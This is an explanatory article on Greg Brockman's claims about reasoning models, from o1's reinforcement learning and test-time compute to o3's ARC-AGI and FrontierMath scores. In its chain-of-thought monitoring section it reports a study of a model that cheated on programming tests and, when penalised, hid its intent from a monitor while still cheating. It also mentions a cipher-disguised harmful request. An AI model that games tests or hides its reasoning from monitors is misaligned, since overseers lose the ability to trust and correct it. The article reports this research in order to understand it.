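# Greg Brockman on reasoning models and test-time compute, from o1 to o3 and after

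## What did Brockman say was new about o1?

Greg Brockman is the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He co-founded the company in 2015 after five years at the payments firm Stripe. He was chief technology officer at both companies and, in 2026, the public face of OpenAI's model Astra, according to the introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

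On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Posting the same day, Brockman called o1 "our first model trained with reinforcement learning to think hard", described it as a "new paradigm" and wrote that reasoning metrics were "a step function improved". The newsletter AINews (2024), which used a language model to write its recap of the day's posts, also credits him with the idea that o1's chain of thought enables "System II thinking", psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning. That phrase may not be his own wording.

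Brockman was on leave when he wrote the post, so he was supporting a launch that his colleagues ran without him. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, reported on 6 August that he had begun a sabbatical, and NBC Boston's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman returns after three months of leave* reported that he did not return as president until November.

### How a reasoning model differs from its predecessors

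Developers build a language model such as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, in stages, starting with pre-training. The model processes a very large collection of text and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm compares the prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the right token slightly more probable. The result is called the base model. For years the surest way to get a better model was scaling, which means pre-training a larger network on more text with more computing power, and the gains were fairly predictable. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traced much of the recent investment in AI to scaling.

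Reinforcement learning trains a model with a score instead of the text it imitates in pre-training. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader rewards the ones that succeed, and the algorithm makes the token sequences in those attempts more probable. Formally, if the model answers problem x with y and earns a reward R(x, y), training adjusts the weights to raise the average of R over the model's own answers. This requires a person or program that can recognise a correct solution, but nobody has to write one out.

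Brockman liked this idea long before he could use it. He told Stratechery that he read Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence when he was first learning to program. He was struck by Turing's "child machine", which a teacher would train with rewards and punishments. Such a machine might solve problems that no programmer knows how to solve.

The chain of thought is the intermediate text a model produces on the way to an answer. It helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token. A model has almost no chance of getting a hard sum right in a single token, but over two hundred tokens it can do more calculation and build each step on the last. None of this was new in 2024. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, linked o1 to the trick of telling a model to "think step by step", which he dated to a May 2022 paper.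 Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* pointed out at the time that most models already worked through hard questions this way by default.

OpenAI added reinforcement learning on the chain of thought itself. Training by trial and error can change which steps the model tends to take, whereas a user writing a prompt can only ask for steps. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, described o1 as the full version of the step-by-step approach, because OpenAI applied it in training as well as in use.

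Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers. It grows with longer chains of thought or more attempts at the same question. Noam Brown, one of the OpenAI researchers behind o1, used Sudoku to explain why this helps on a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. A solver can try many possibilities, and it is easy to tell when one is right. Extra working does much less for a question such as the date of a treaty, because the model either learned the date in pre-training or didn't.

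Reasoning also costs money on every question. In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, Nathan Lambert described a simple query for which o1 used 225 tokens, where he thought a normal model should need 10 to 12. Willison noted that users pay for these reasoning tokens although they cannot see them.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

Most of what OpenAI made public is in its launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which describes a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" and a "highly data-efficient" training process. According to OpenAI, the model learned during training to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and switch approach when one fails. OpenAI added that the limits on scaling this method "differ substantially" from those on pre-training, but did not say what they were.

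OpenAI staff gave a few more details in a question-and-answer session for developers. According to notes in *Chain of Thought Reasoning, the New LLM Breakthrough*, a post on the blog of the business school IESE, they said that o1 was a single model, that it was the same size as the early version, o1-preview, and that the smaller o1-mini had much more science and mathematics in its training data. They also said that GPT-4o could not match o1, however cleverly it was prompted. OpenAI told reporters that for o1 it had used a completely new optimisation algorithm and a dataset made for the purpose.

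Awesome Papernotes' *OpenAI o1*, an unsigned set of study notes, lists the reward, data mixture, model size and optimiser among the details of o1 that OpenAI withheld. The reward is probably the most interesting gap. A developer can reward a correct final answer or each sound step along the way, and the second is quite a different project because it needs a grader that can judge reasoning. OpenAI's remark that o1 "learns to hone its chain of thought" is weak evidence for step-by-step rewards, though IESE's blogger took it as a strong hint. Rewarding only final answers also hones the chain, because it makes chains that end well more probable, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 with its openly described R1-Zero model.

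Lambert also could not tell whether several models worked together when o1 answered a user, though he had no doubt that OpenAI had used some kind of search based on reinforcement learning in training. An OpenAI representative had called o1 a "model" and "not a system", but Lambert wrote in Interconnects that this might not be the whole story. Outsiders could test the new paradigm's results but could not inspect how OpenAI had produced them.

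### Was the improvement a step function?

OpenAI's main evidence came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-problem contest for the strongest high-school students in the United States. Each answer is a whole number, so a computer can mark it. OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on the exam, one against train-time compute (here the computing power spent on reinforcement learning) and the other against test-time compute. In both charts, accuracy rises with compute, which is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

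Because the compute axis is logarithmic, a straight line on such a chart means that accuracy is roughly a + b·log₁₀(C), where C is the compute. Each tenfold increase in C adds the same b percentage points, so each further gain of that size takes ten times as much compute as the one before. The line has to bend eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. OpenAI put no units on the compute axes, so a reader can't tell how many chips or dollars a point of accuracy required.

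The scores OpenAI printed below the post are more informative than the charts. GPQA Diamond, in the lower half of this table, is a set of difficult physics, chemistry and biology questions.

| Test (% correct) | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 attempts | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
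| GPQA Diamond, majority vote of 64 attempts | 56.1 | 78.3 | 78.0 |

(In the body of the post OpenAI gives GPT-4o's AIME average as 12%, which matches neither figure. The difference is too small to matter.)

On AIME, voting across 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score by four points, but that was still about sixty points below o1's score with a single attempt. Resampling the old model therefore couldn't replace the new training. This supports Brockman fairly directly, since the AIME score did jump from one OpenAI model to the next. With 1,000 attempts and a learned scoring function to pick among them, o1 reached 93%. On the science questions, however, voting added less than a point to o1's score. More attempts help when the right answers agree and the wrong ones vary, but not when the model makes the same mistake every time.

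"Step function" fits the charts less well. OpenAI wrote in the caption that o1's performance improves "smoothly" with compute. The two descriptions are compatible because Brockman was comparing models, while the charts show the progress of one. Still, it would be a misreading of the evidence to take the jump between models for a sudden threshold in the technology.

o1-preview also improved on GPT-4o in fewer areas than the phrase "new paradigm" might suggest. In OpenAI's blind comparisons, people preferred o1-preview by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some writing tasks. It was weaker than GPT-4o on factual knowledge, and it could not browse the web or handle files. ARC Prize reported modest scores on its puzzles and asked whether o1 was a new paradigm, a question it returned to with o3 that December.

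### Buying points with attempts

The launch post's clearest example of test-time compute is from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming contest for secondary-school students. OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and tested it on the 2024 contest under the same rules as human contestants, with ten hours to solve six problems and at most 50 submissions for each.

For each problem, the system wrote many candidate programs and chose 50 to submit. It selected them using their results on the contest's public test cases, their results on test cases the model had written, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, which put it at the 49th percentile of contestants. OpenAI calculated that it would have averaged 156 points if it had submitted 50 candidates at random.

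OpenAI then raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection step. The score rose to 362.14, above the gold-medal threshold. The fair comparison is with the 156 points for random submission, which also involved no selection, so allowing 200 times as many submissions added about 206 points.

Simple probability accounts for most of this. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − 0.999ᵏ, or about 5% for 50 tries and more than 99.99% for 10,000. Real attempts are not independent, and the model can't solve some problems at all, which is presumably why 10,000 submissions still missed well over a third of the 600 available points.

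At 10,000 submissions, the contest's official grader told the system which programs worked. This reliance on a grader limits a lot of test-time compute. A student with a maths problem or a company with a legal question has no such grader, so the score of 213 is a better guide for them because it reflects the points lost by having to guess which answer is right. The score of 362 shows that the model could already produce correct programs, though with low probability, and further training might make them more likely on the first try.

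### Reasoning about safety rules

Brockman wrote about reasoning models again on 20 December 2024, this time about their use in safety. "A great use of reasoning models is to improve alignment", he wrote, referring to the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He was writing about a method OpenAI published that day, which Melody Guan and colleagues at the company describe in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024).

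Developers had usually taught a model to refuse dangerous requests by showing it examples of good and bad answers, from which it had to infer the rules. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the rules directly. Guan and colleagues started with a reasoning model that had no safety training. They gave it each request with the relevant passage of OpenAI's safety policy, and had it write a chain of thought that applied the policy before answering. No person wrote any of these chains. A second model, which also had the policy, graded the results, and the researchers kept the good ones. Then they deleted the policy from the prompts and trained the model on what remained, so that it learned to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning, again using a grader that had the policy.

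In the paper's opening example, a user uses a simple letter-substitution cipher to disguise a request for untraceable ways to take payments. The model decodes the text, recalls in its chain of thought that the policy forbids helping with this, and refuses.

Safety training that makes a model better at resisting manipulation usually also makes it refuse more harmless questions. Guan and colleagues' main result was that o1 resisted manipulation better than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless questions. They also reported that this behaviour carried over to kinds of request not included in its training. In o1's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, OpenAI (2024) named deliberative alignment as the way o1 reasons about policy.

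The September post already included figures for o1-preview. On StrongREJECT, which tests a model against the most effective known tricks for getting round its rules, GPT-4o scored 0.22 and o1-preview 0.84. On XSTest, which consists of innocent questions that merely sound dangerous, the share that received a proper answer rose from 92.4% to 97.6%. The two models differ in many ways, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the method. They do make Brockman's sentence reasonable if "alignment" here means following a written policy on what to refuse. Refusal tests barely measure whether a model pursues the right goals over a long stretch of independent work, which is a much larger question. OpenAI (2024) also cautioned in the system card that chain-of-thought training could increase "potential risks that stem from heightened intelligence".

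### Can people check a model by reading its reasoning?

OpenAI's second safety hope for o1 was that people could read its reasoning in plain language and catch it planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI wrote of being able to "read the mind" of the model, for instance to look for signs that it was manipulating a user. For this to work, it said, the chain of thought must be legible, so that a person can follow it, and faithful, so that it reflects what produces the answer. By December OpenAI was "wary" that chains of thought "may not be fully legible and faithful in the future or even now".

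OpenAI also concluded from this that it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain, because a model under pressure to write acceptable thoughts might learn only to make its thoughts look acceptable. This is in tension with deliberative alignment, which trains a model on chains that cite policy. Guan and colleagues partly resolved the tension by hiding the chain from the grader during reinforcement learning, so that only the final answer earned a reward. But the earlier training stage did shape the chain, so when such a model cites a safety rule in its reasoning, the citation is partly a trained habit.

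Within six months OpenAI's own researchers had good evidence that the danger was real. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues studied a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by passing the tests without solving the problem. The model often discussed the cheating openly in its chain of thought, where a second model could read and flag it. The researchers then reduced the first model's reward when its chain of thought showed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model hid its intent and went on cheating. The penalty changed what the model wrote more than what it did, which made the chain of thought a much worse guide to its behaviour. This doesn't rule out the hope of 2024, but it shows how fragile the arrangement is. Baker and colleagues advised developers not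 to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

Chains of thought can become harder to read even without such a penalty. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of the safety lab Apollo Research discussed a reasoning model that fills its chains with odd shorthand such as "vantage", "marinade" and "watchers". This vocabulary grew sharply during training for capability, and the meaning of the words shifts with context. Schoen's best guess is that they work like a person's notes to self and are not an attempt to hide anything. Even so, they make it hard to convince a sceptic that a given passage shows bad intent rather than confusion.

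Brockman has talked about this since, though much of the record is secondhand. He appeared on the technology talk show TBPN on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI launched GPT-5. According to TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman traces OpenAI's journey from GPT-1 to GPT-5* (2025), a machine-written summary, he worried about a model producing a 10,000-line program, which nobody can practically review. The summary reports that he suggested having teams of AI agents review the work, and not training the chain of thought to look good, so that it stays readable. Leaving the chain of thought untrained in this way had been OpenAI's rule since 2024, and experiments by Baker and colleagues had supported it five months before the broadcast.

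OpenAI's staff can check a model by reading its raw chain of thought, but its customers can't. OpenAI never showed users o1's raw chain, only a summary written by a model. In the launch post, it explained this decision by citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the chain fit for monitoring. In April 2026 Brockman spent about a minute on the subject in The Knowledge Project's *OpenAI Co-Founder* (2026), in a segment titled "Why ChatGPT No Longer Shows Reasoning". Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, the podcast's own page, lists the topic without giving his answer. According to a garbled machine summary from Summify, he said that hidden reasoning makes OpenAI's models harder to copy. That would fit the "competitive advantage" cited in 2024, but machine summaries of the episode disagree about the reason he gave.

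In the 2026 interview with Stratechery, Brockman described a different kind of check. OpenAI had used one of its models to optimise the design of a computer chip. With a month left before a deadline, the engineers ran more optimisations instead of reading the finished ones, because they could verify by other means that the design was correct. They read the changes afterwards. Brockman was comfortable with this where "sufficient guardrails" exist, and chip design has unusually good ones. Later, the interviewer asked whether giving ever more capable systems fewer rules must lead to systems nobody can control. Brockman replied that OpenAI could see "line of sight for things like monitorability", which implies that monitorability was still some way off.

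## What did o3's ARC-AGI results show, and was it a breakthrough?

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced test results for o3, the successor to o1, months before releasing it. According to ForkLog, Brockman wrote on X that day that o3 "is a breakthrough, with a step function improvement on our hardest benchmarks". *o3, Oh My*, a round-up of reactions, has "most challenging" instead of "hardest".

The post doesn't name a benchmark. The results on the ARC-AGI puzzles and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, drew most of the attention. Brockman has apparently not discussed the ARC-AGI result anywhere else, although an old post on X is easy to miss. He didn't present it either. The Greg who joined OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the launch livestream was Greg Kamradt, who runs ARC Prize, as Kamradt confirmed to MLOps Community. When OpenAI launched Astra in September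 2026, it advertised a score of 99.9% on the newest ARC-AGI test, but Brockman didn't mention the test in his long interview with Stratechery about the model. The evidence for what he called a "breakthrough" therefore comes from other people.

### A test that practice should not help with

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills instead, and built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to do that.

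In each task the solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. In a simple puzzle, every "before" grid contains several objects, and the "after" grid lacks the top and bottom ones. The solver must work out the rule and produce the "after" grid for a new example. A single wrong cell counts as failure, though ARC Prize allows two guesses. The tasks assume only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is, how to count and what symmetry looks like. Memorised answers should help little, because the rule changes from task to task and the final test uses unpublished tasks.

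Chollet made 1,000 tasks by hand. He published 800, half for training and half for practice evaluations. Of the rest, 100 are fully private and 100 are "semi-private". The semi-private set exists because testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to its developer's servers.

### The December scores and their price

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two settings on the semi-private set. GPT-4o had managed 5%.

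| Setting | Attempts per task | Score | Total tokens | Estimated cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| High compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |

Dividing the tokens by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both settings. The extra compute therefore went into more attempts, not longer ones. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that, as she understood it, the system returned the most common answer.

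ARC Prize says the higher-scoring run used 172 times as much compute. Since log₁₀(172) is about 2.24, the 11.8 extra points work out to roughly 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI's charts for o1 show the same kind of diminishing return. The 5-point figure is rough because it rests on two measurements and about a dozen puzzles.

The costs are estimates too, since OpenAI never sold this version of o3. At the launch the low-compute setting was supposed to cost about $20 a task, while people did the same puzzles for about $5 each. Mitchell cited an estimate of over $1 million for the whole high-compute evaluation. ARC Prize recalculated the costs in March 2025 using the price of o1-pro, and again that December using the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. The second revision produced the figures above, but one row of ARC Prize's table, for the public tasks, still seems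 to use the March price of about $600 per million. At that price the low-compute run would have cost about $20,000, twice the $10,000 limit under which ARC Prize had ranked it first. At $80 per million the estimate is $2,680, well under the limit.

### Why Chollet agreed with Brockman

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough, marking a qualitative shift in AI capabilities". His verdict carries more weight than OpenAI's because he had designed the test to expose what he saw as the main weakness of language models. ARC Prize also used Brockman's phrase, describing a "step-function increase".

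Chollet thinks of a language model as a store of millions of small programs, from which a prompt retrieves one. This works well until a task needs a combination that isn't in the store. Four years of scaling had taken OpenAI's models from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, and he didn't believe that further scaling would have produced o3's result. He thought o3 could put together a new program while answering, and speculated that it did this by searching through many possible chains of thought, with a second model to judge them. Mitchell quoted Nathan Lambert's view that o3 could be just one language model writing text, with no such search. Chollet's case for a breakthrough would still hold if Lambert were right, because it rests mainly on o3 solving tasks that were new to it.

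The jump looks less sudden when the models in between are included. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reproduces a list by ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop that gives o1-preview 21%, o1 at high effort 32% and o1 Pro about 50%. Much of the climb from 5% to 76% had happened before o3. Specialised programs had also reached about 55% in that year's ARC Prize competition, and ARC Prize acknowledged that combining many low-compute entries gave 81% on the private set. The 5% baseline is fair for a general-purpose model of the older kind, but it makes the puzzles look harder for computers than they were.

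FrontierMath provides separate evidence because it tests mathematics, not the coloured-grid puzzles used in ARC-AGI. Its problems were unpublished and hard even for strong mathematicians. According to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*, o3 solved 25.2% of them, while existing models solved only 2%. Together, the FrontierMath and ARC-AGI results are good support for Brockman's use of the plural "benchmarks".

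### Practice, cost and easy mistakes

OpenAI had trained the tested o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles. Knoop's list marks only o3 as "tuned", so the comparison with GPT-4o is not like for like. In OpenAI's defence, Chollet published those puzzles for training, and the semi-private test used different ones. Mitchell replies that a solver was supposed to need almost no practice. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how many points the training added.

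She also objected to the 1,024 attempts per puzzle. At first she called this "brute-force compute", then decided the term was wrong because the model generates its attempts intelligently instead of trying everything. Her objection still applies to the 87.5% score, since Chollet's idea of intelligence includes using few resources. It is much weaker against the 75.7% score, which took six attempts per puzzle.

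Even with high compute, o3 failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, and ARC Prize described the ones it failed as straightforward for humans. Fortune (2024) quoted Chollet as saying that o3 still couldn't solve a "fair number" of simple tasks. These failures are odd for a system that had beaten the average person, who scores 64% on that set. They are a good reason to doubt that o3 thought like a person, though Brockman's post didn't claim that it did.

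The FrontierMath result had a different problem. The research group Epoch AI made the benchmark in collaboration with OpenAI, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI o3 Model Is a Message From the Future* mentioned at the time. In January 2025, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. That access doesn't prove OpenAI trained on them, and Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed not to. Still, OpenAI had reported its own score on a test it had funded, so the result needed an outside check, and the first one was disappointing.

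### The o3 that people could use

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Brockman promoted o3 and the smaller o4-mini by saying top scientists credited them with "legitimately good and useful novel ideas". ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported OpenAI's confirmation that the released o3 was a different model from the preview ARC Prize had tested, tuned for chat and able to take images. OpenAI hadn't trained the released model directly on ARC puzzles, and it offered users less test-time compute than the preview had used.

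On the semi-private set, the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but the easier tasks tended to finish first, so ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard. OpenAI wrote in its release post that o3's performance "keeps climbing" if it is allowed to think longer, but ARC Prize couldn't confirm that on these puzzles.

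The released model scored about 10% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's own test, well below the 25.2% OpenAI reported in December. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more compute, better supporting software or a different selection of problems. Anyone who bought access in April expecting December's results had reason to feel misled.

The released scores also partly address the complaint about practice. o3 reached 53% without direct training on the puzzles, when ordinary chain-of-thought systems were stuck at around 30%, according to ARC Prize. o3 had probably still seen some of the puzzles indirectly, because the public ones are widely available online. The gain of more than 20 points is still large, and it seems a better estimate of what an ordinary user got from o3 than the jump from 5% to 87.5%.

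### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Mitchell's main question was whether o3 solved the puzzles using the ideas their designer had in mind. She gave the example of a neural network that learned to play the video game Breakout very well. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network's performance collapsed. It had apparently learned which patterns of pixels went with which moves, without learning what a paddle was.

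She and her colleagues later tested this on the released o3 in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025). They used ConceptARC, 480 easier puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked each model for the rule as well as the finished grid, then judged by hand whether the rule captured the intended idea. With the grids written out as numbers, o3 at medium effort got 77.1% right, compared with 73% for people working from images.

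Across the whole set, the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. For the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, o3 proposed deleting all the smallest objects, which didn't fit the examples. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, broke ties using the arbitrary numbers that stood for colours, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

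A model's stated rule may not be how it solved the puzzle, but the finished grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. Accuracy could also understate how well a model had grasped a rule. When o3 had to work from images, its score fell to 5.6%, or 29.2% with programming tools, although the models often described the right rule and then failed to draw the grid. An ARC score is therefore not a direct measure of human-like abstraction. The improvement Brockman announced still stands, but it was in solving ARC puzzles and may not reflect an equal gain in abstraction.

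### ARC-AGI at the end of 2026

Later models have far outperformed both versions of o3. This table combines ARC Prize's April 2025 scores for the released o3 with recent entries from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | April 2025 | 53% | 2.9% | – |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
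| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Ten entries in ARC Prize's list now tie at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so it no longer separates the best models. Models from dozens of companies have also been exposed to the semi-private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that this carries "some risk of leakage" for ARC-AGI-2, though leaked puzzles are unlikely to explain gains this large across three different tests.

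ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder rules, often several at once. In December 2024 Chollet predicted that it might bring o3 below 30% even at high compute, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. The released o3 stayed under 3%, but his forecast was about the preview, for which ARC Prize seems never to have published an ARC-AGI-2 score. The test came out in March 2025, and sixteen months later GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%. GPT-6.2 now scores about what Chollet expected of a smart person.

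Models progressed even faster on ARC-AGI-3. It replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. Vig (2026) reported that the best model scored 0.37% when the benchmark came out in spring 2026. By September, Astra, the leading GPT-6 model, had nearly finished it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It calls this a step-function change but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

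Astra's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning from move to move. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the difference to the software. That goes a bit far, since the second harness keeps Astra's own work and doesn't solve the games for it. But the harness mattered more than reasoning effort. With its earlier reasoning preserved, Astra scored 96.7% with effort set to "none" and 98.6% at the maximum, so most of the benefit on this test came from remembering what it had already worked out.

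## Why does Brockman think reinforcement learning extends scaling, and does the evidence agree?

Brockman's faith in reinforcement learning comes from OpenAI's work on Dota 2, a five-on-five video game, and predates any language model the company has sold. In Cheeky Pint's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the scaling hypothesis* (2025), he told Stripe co-founder John Collison that his colleagues Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor trained their first small agent on 16 processor cores and then moved to 32. Every week, he recalled, he came back to find that both the number of cores and the performance had doubled. He told the same story in 2026 during the court battle between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, according to The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2* (2026).

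*OpenAI LIVE* (2025), a transcript of the TBPN broadcast of 7 August 2025, includes Brockman's explanation that OpenAI's Dota project was meant to produce new algorithms, because everyone "knew" that the existing ones didn't scale. Pachocki and Sidor asked whether anyone had tested this, and nobody really had. Sidor said in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* that most of the work was engineering. Brockman concluded from the experience that, as a general rule, you should push an existing method until it breaks, because either it never does or you end up with a real problem to solve.

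The phrase "twice the performance" is imprecise, though. In another interview, quoted by Ivers in *Two Interviews with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said the agent's "true skill" kept going up. He presumably meant TrueSkill, a rating that estimates a player's strength from wins and losses. The rating has no natural zero, so it can't meaningfully double. If it rose by the same amount with each doubling of cores, it would show the same diminishing returns as o1's charts.

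Dota also suits this method unusually well because copies of the bot can play each other around the clock and the game records who won. Even so, Brockman said on Cheeky Pint that the bot lost a tournament game because a professional used an item it had never trained against. The team added the item overnight. The retrained bot began taking seemingly unnecessary damage, which turned out to be bait, and it beat the semi-professional who tried to kill it. The bot learned this strategy through practice, without anyone designing it, but only after the engineers added the missing item to its training.

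### From GPT-4 to learning by trying

Brockman gives his fullest account of how this led to reasoning models in *Greg Brockman on OpenAI's Road to AGI*, an August 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast. The details here come from short quotations and a machine summary, so his exact wording is less certain than the general outline of what he said. According to Summify's *Greg Brockman on OpenAI's Road to AGI*, he said GPT-4 was capable but unreliable, and that OpenAI turned to reinforcement learning so that a model could test its ideas and learn from the feedback.

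This is close to the child machine that Brockman admired in Turing's 1950 paper. According to Summify, he also borrowed Turing's idea of "supercritical" learning. In the same paper, Turing compared minds to piles of nuclear fuel. In most minds a new idea dies away, as a reaction does in a small pile, but in a few it sets off a whole theory. Brockman apparently wants models that work out the second- and third-order consequences of what they learn.

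Brockman links reinforcement learning to scaling through data. Pre-training needs text, and by 2023 many people in the field expected developers to run short of it. When Collison asked what had happened to this "data wall", Brockman answered that reinforcement learning is "a data production mechanism". The model trains on its own successful attempts, and the improved model then produces better ones, so more computing power means more data as well as more training. He sees this as part of a longer pattern described by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in which progress from each technique follows an S-curve that flattens out, and people find another technique in time.

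Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objected in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that this data provides very little information for the compute needed to produce it. Pre-training corrects the model at every token, whereas a pass-or-fail grade at the end of a 10,000-token chain of thought provides at most one bit. If the model passes only 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits, because nearly every attempt fails and an expected failure adds almost no information.

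Ivers quotes a partial reply from Brockman, who said that when models are extremely capable, the value of a token they generate is "extremely high". A single bit that picks out a correct proof may well be worth more than thousands of corrections on ordinary web pages. But the method then depends on having a strong model to begin with. It also requires a lot of compute, which fits Brockman's conclusion in the same interview that "the bottleneck is always compute."

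### Do the three kinds of compute multiply?

On TBPN, Brockman listed pre-training, reinforcement learning and test-time compute, and said that "all three of these things multiply". The transcript, *OpenAI LIVE*, gives no formula.

Suppose each of the three contributes a factor of 2. Their sum is 6 and their product is 8. Doubling the reinforcement learning factor raises the sum to 8 and the product to 16. Now suppose OpenAI had first improved pre-training so that its factor was 10. The same doubling would still add 2 to the sum, but it would add 40 to the product instead of 8. If Brockman is right, work on one stage makes work on the others more valuable, and a company that neglects any stage gets less from its spending on the rest.

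There is good reason to expect reinforcement learning to work better on a stronger base model, because it can only reward successes that occur. Suppose the model gets 16 tries at each problem. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is about 1.6%. If each try has a 5% chance, it is 56%. A modest improvement in the base model can therefore make a problem useful for training when it was almost useless before.

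DeepSeek's report on its R1 model (2025) includes a rough test. Reinforcement learning without any worked examples took DeepSeek's large base model to 71.0% on AIME. A similar procedure took a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, about a twentieth of the size, to 47.0%. The larger model scored higher, as Brockman would expect, but this isn't a clean experiment because the models differed in more than size.

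Brockman's claim that the stages multiply is hard to test because he never said what quantity multiplies. If capability is a product of powers of compute, its logarithm is a sum, so a chart with logarithmic axes can make a product look like addition. The result also depends on how gains are measured. In OpenAI's AIME tests, voting among 64 attempts added 4.1 points to GPT-4o's score and 8.9 to o1's, so test-time compute seems to be worth more after reinforcement learning. In relative terms, though, voting improved GPT-4o's score by 44% and o1's by only 12%. "Multiply" is best read as a claim that the stages help each other, rather than as a law with known exponents.

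### Base models return to the foreground

By April 2026 Brockman was giving pre-training more of the credit. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked him what had happened in December 2025, when many programmers began to trust AI to work alone for hours. Brockman said that new models had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%, and that "a lot of it is about the better base models". He described a forthcoming model, Spud, as a new base that drew on perhaps two years of research. He described reinforcement learning as a later stage, in which the model practises solving problems by applying what it has learned about the world.

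The 20% and 80% are Brockman's impressions, not measurements. At a Sequoia Capital event the same month, he used the same numbers for something different, the share of code that AI tools write, according to the transcript *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026). His interview with Kantrowitz also suggests another cause for the jump. He said that around the middle of 2025, OpenAI got serious about the messiness of real software and built training environments that exposed models to interruptions and untidy codebases. This is a more practical kind of reinforcement learning, and it could explain a good part of a jump in coding six months later. OpenAI has not published a comparison that would separate the effects of the two causes.

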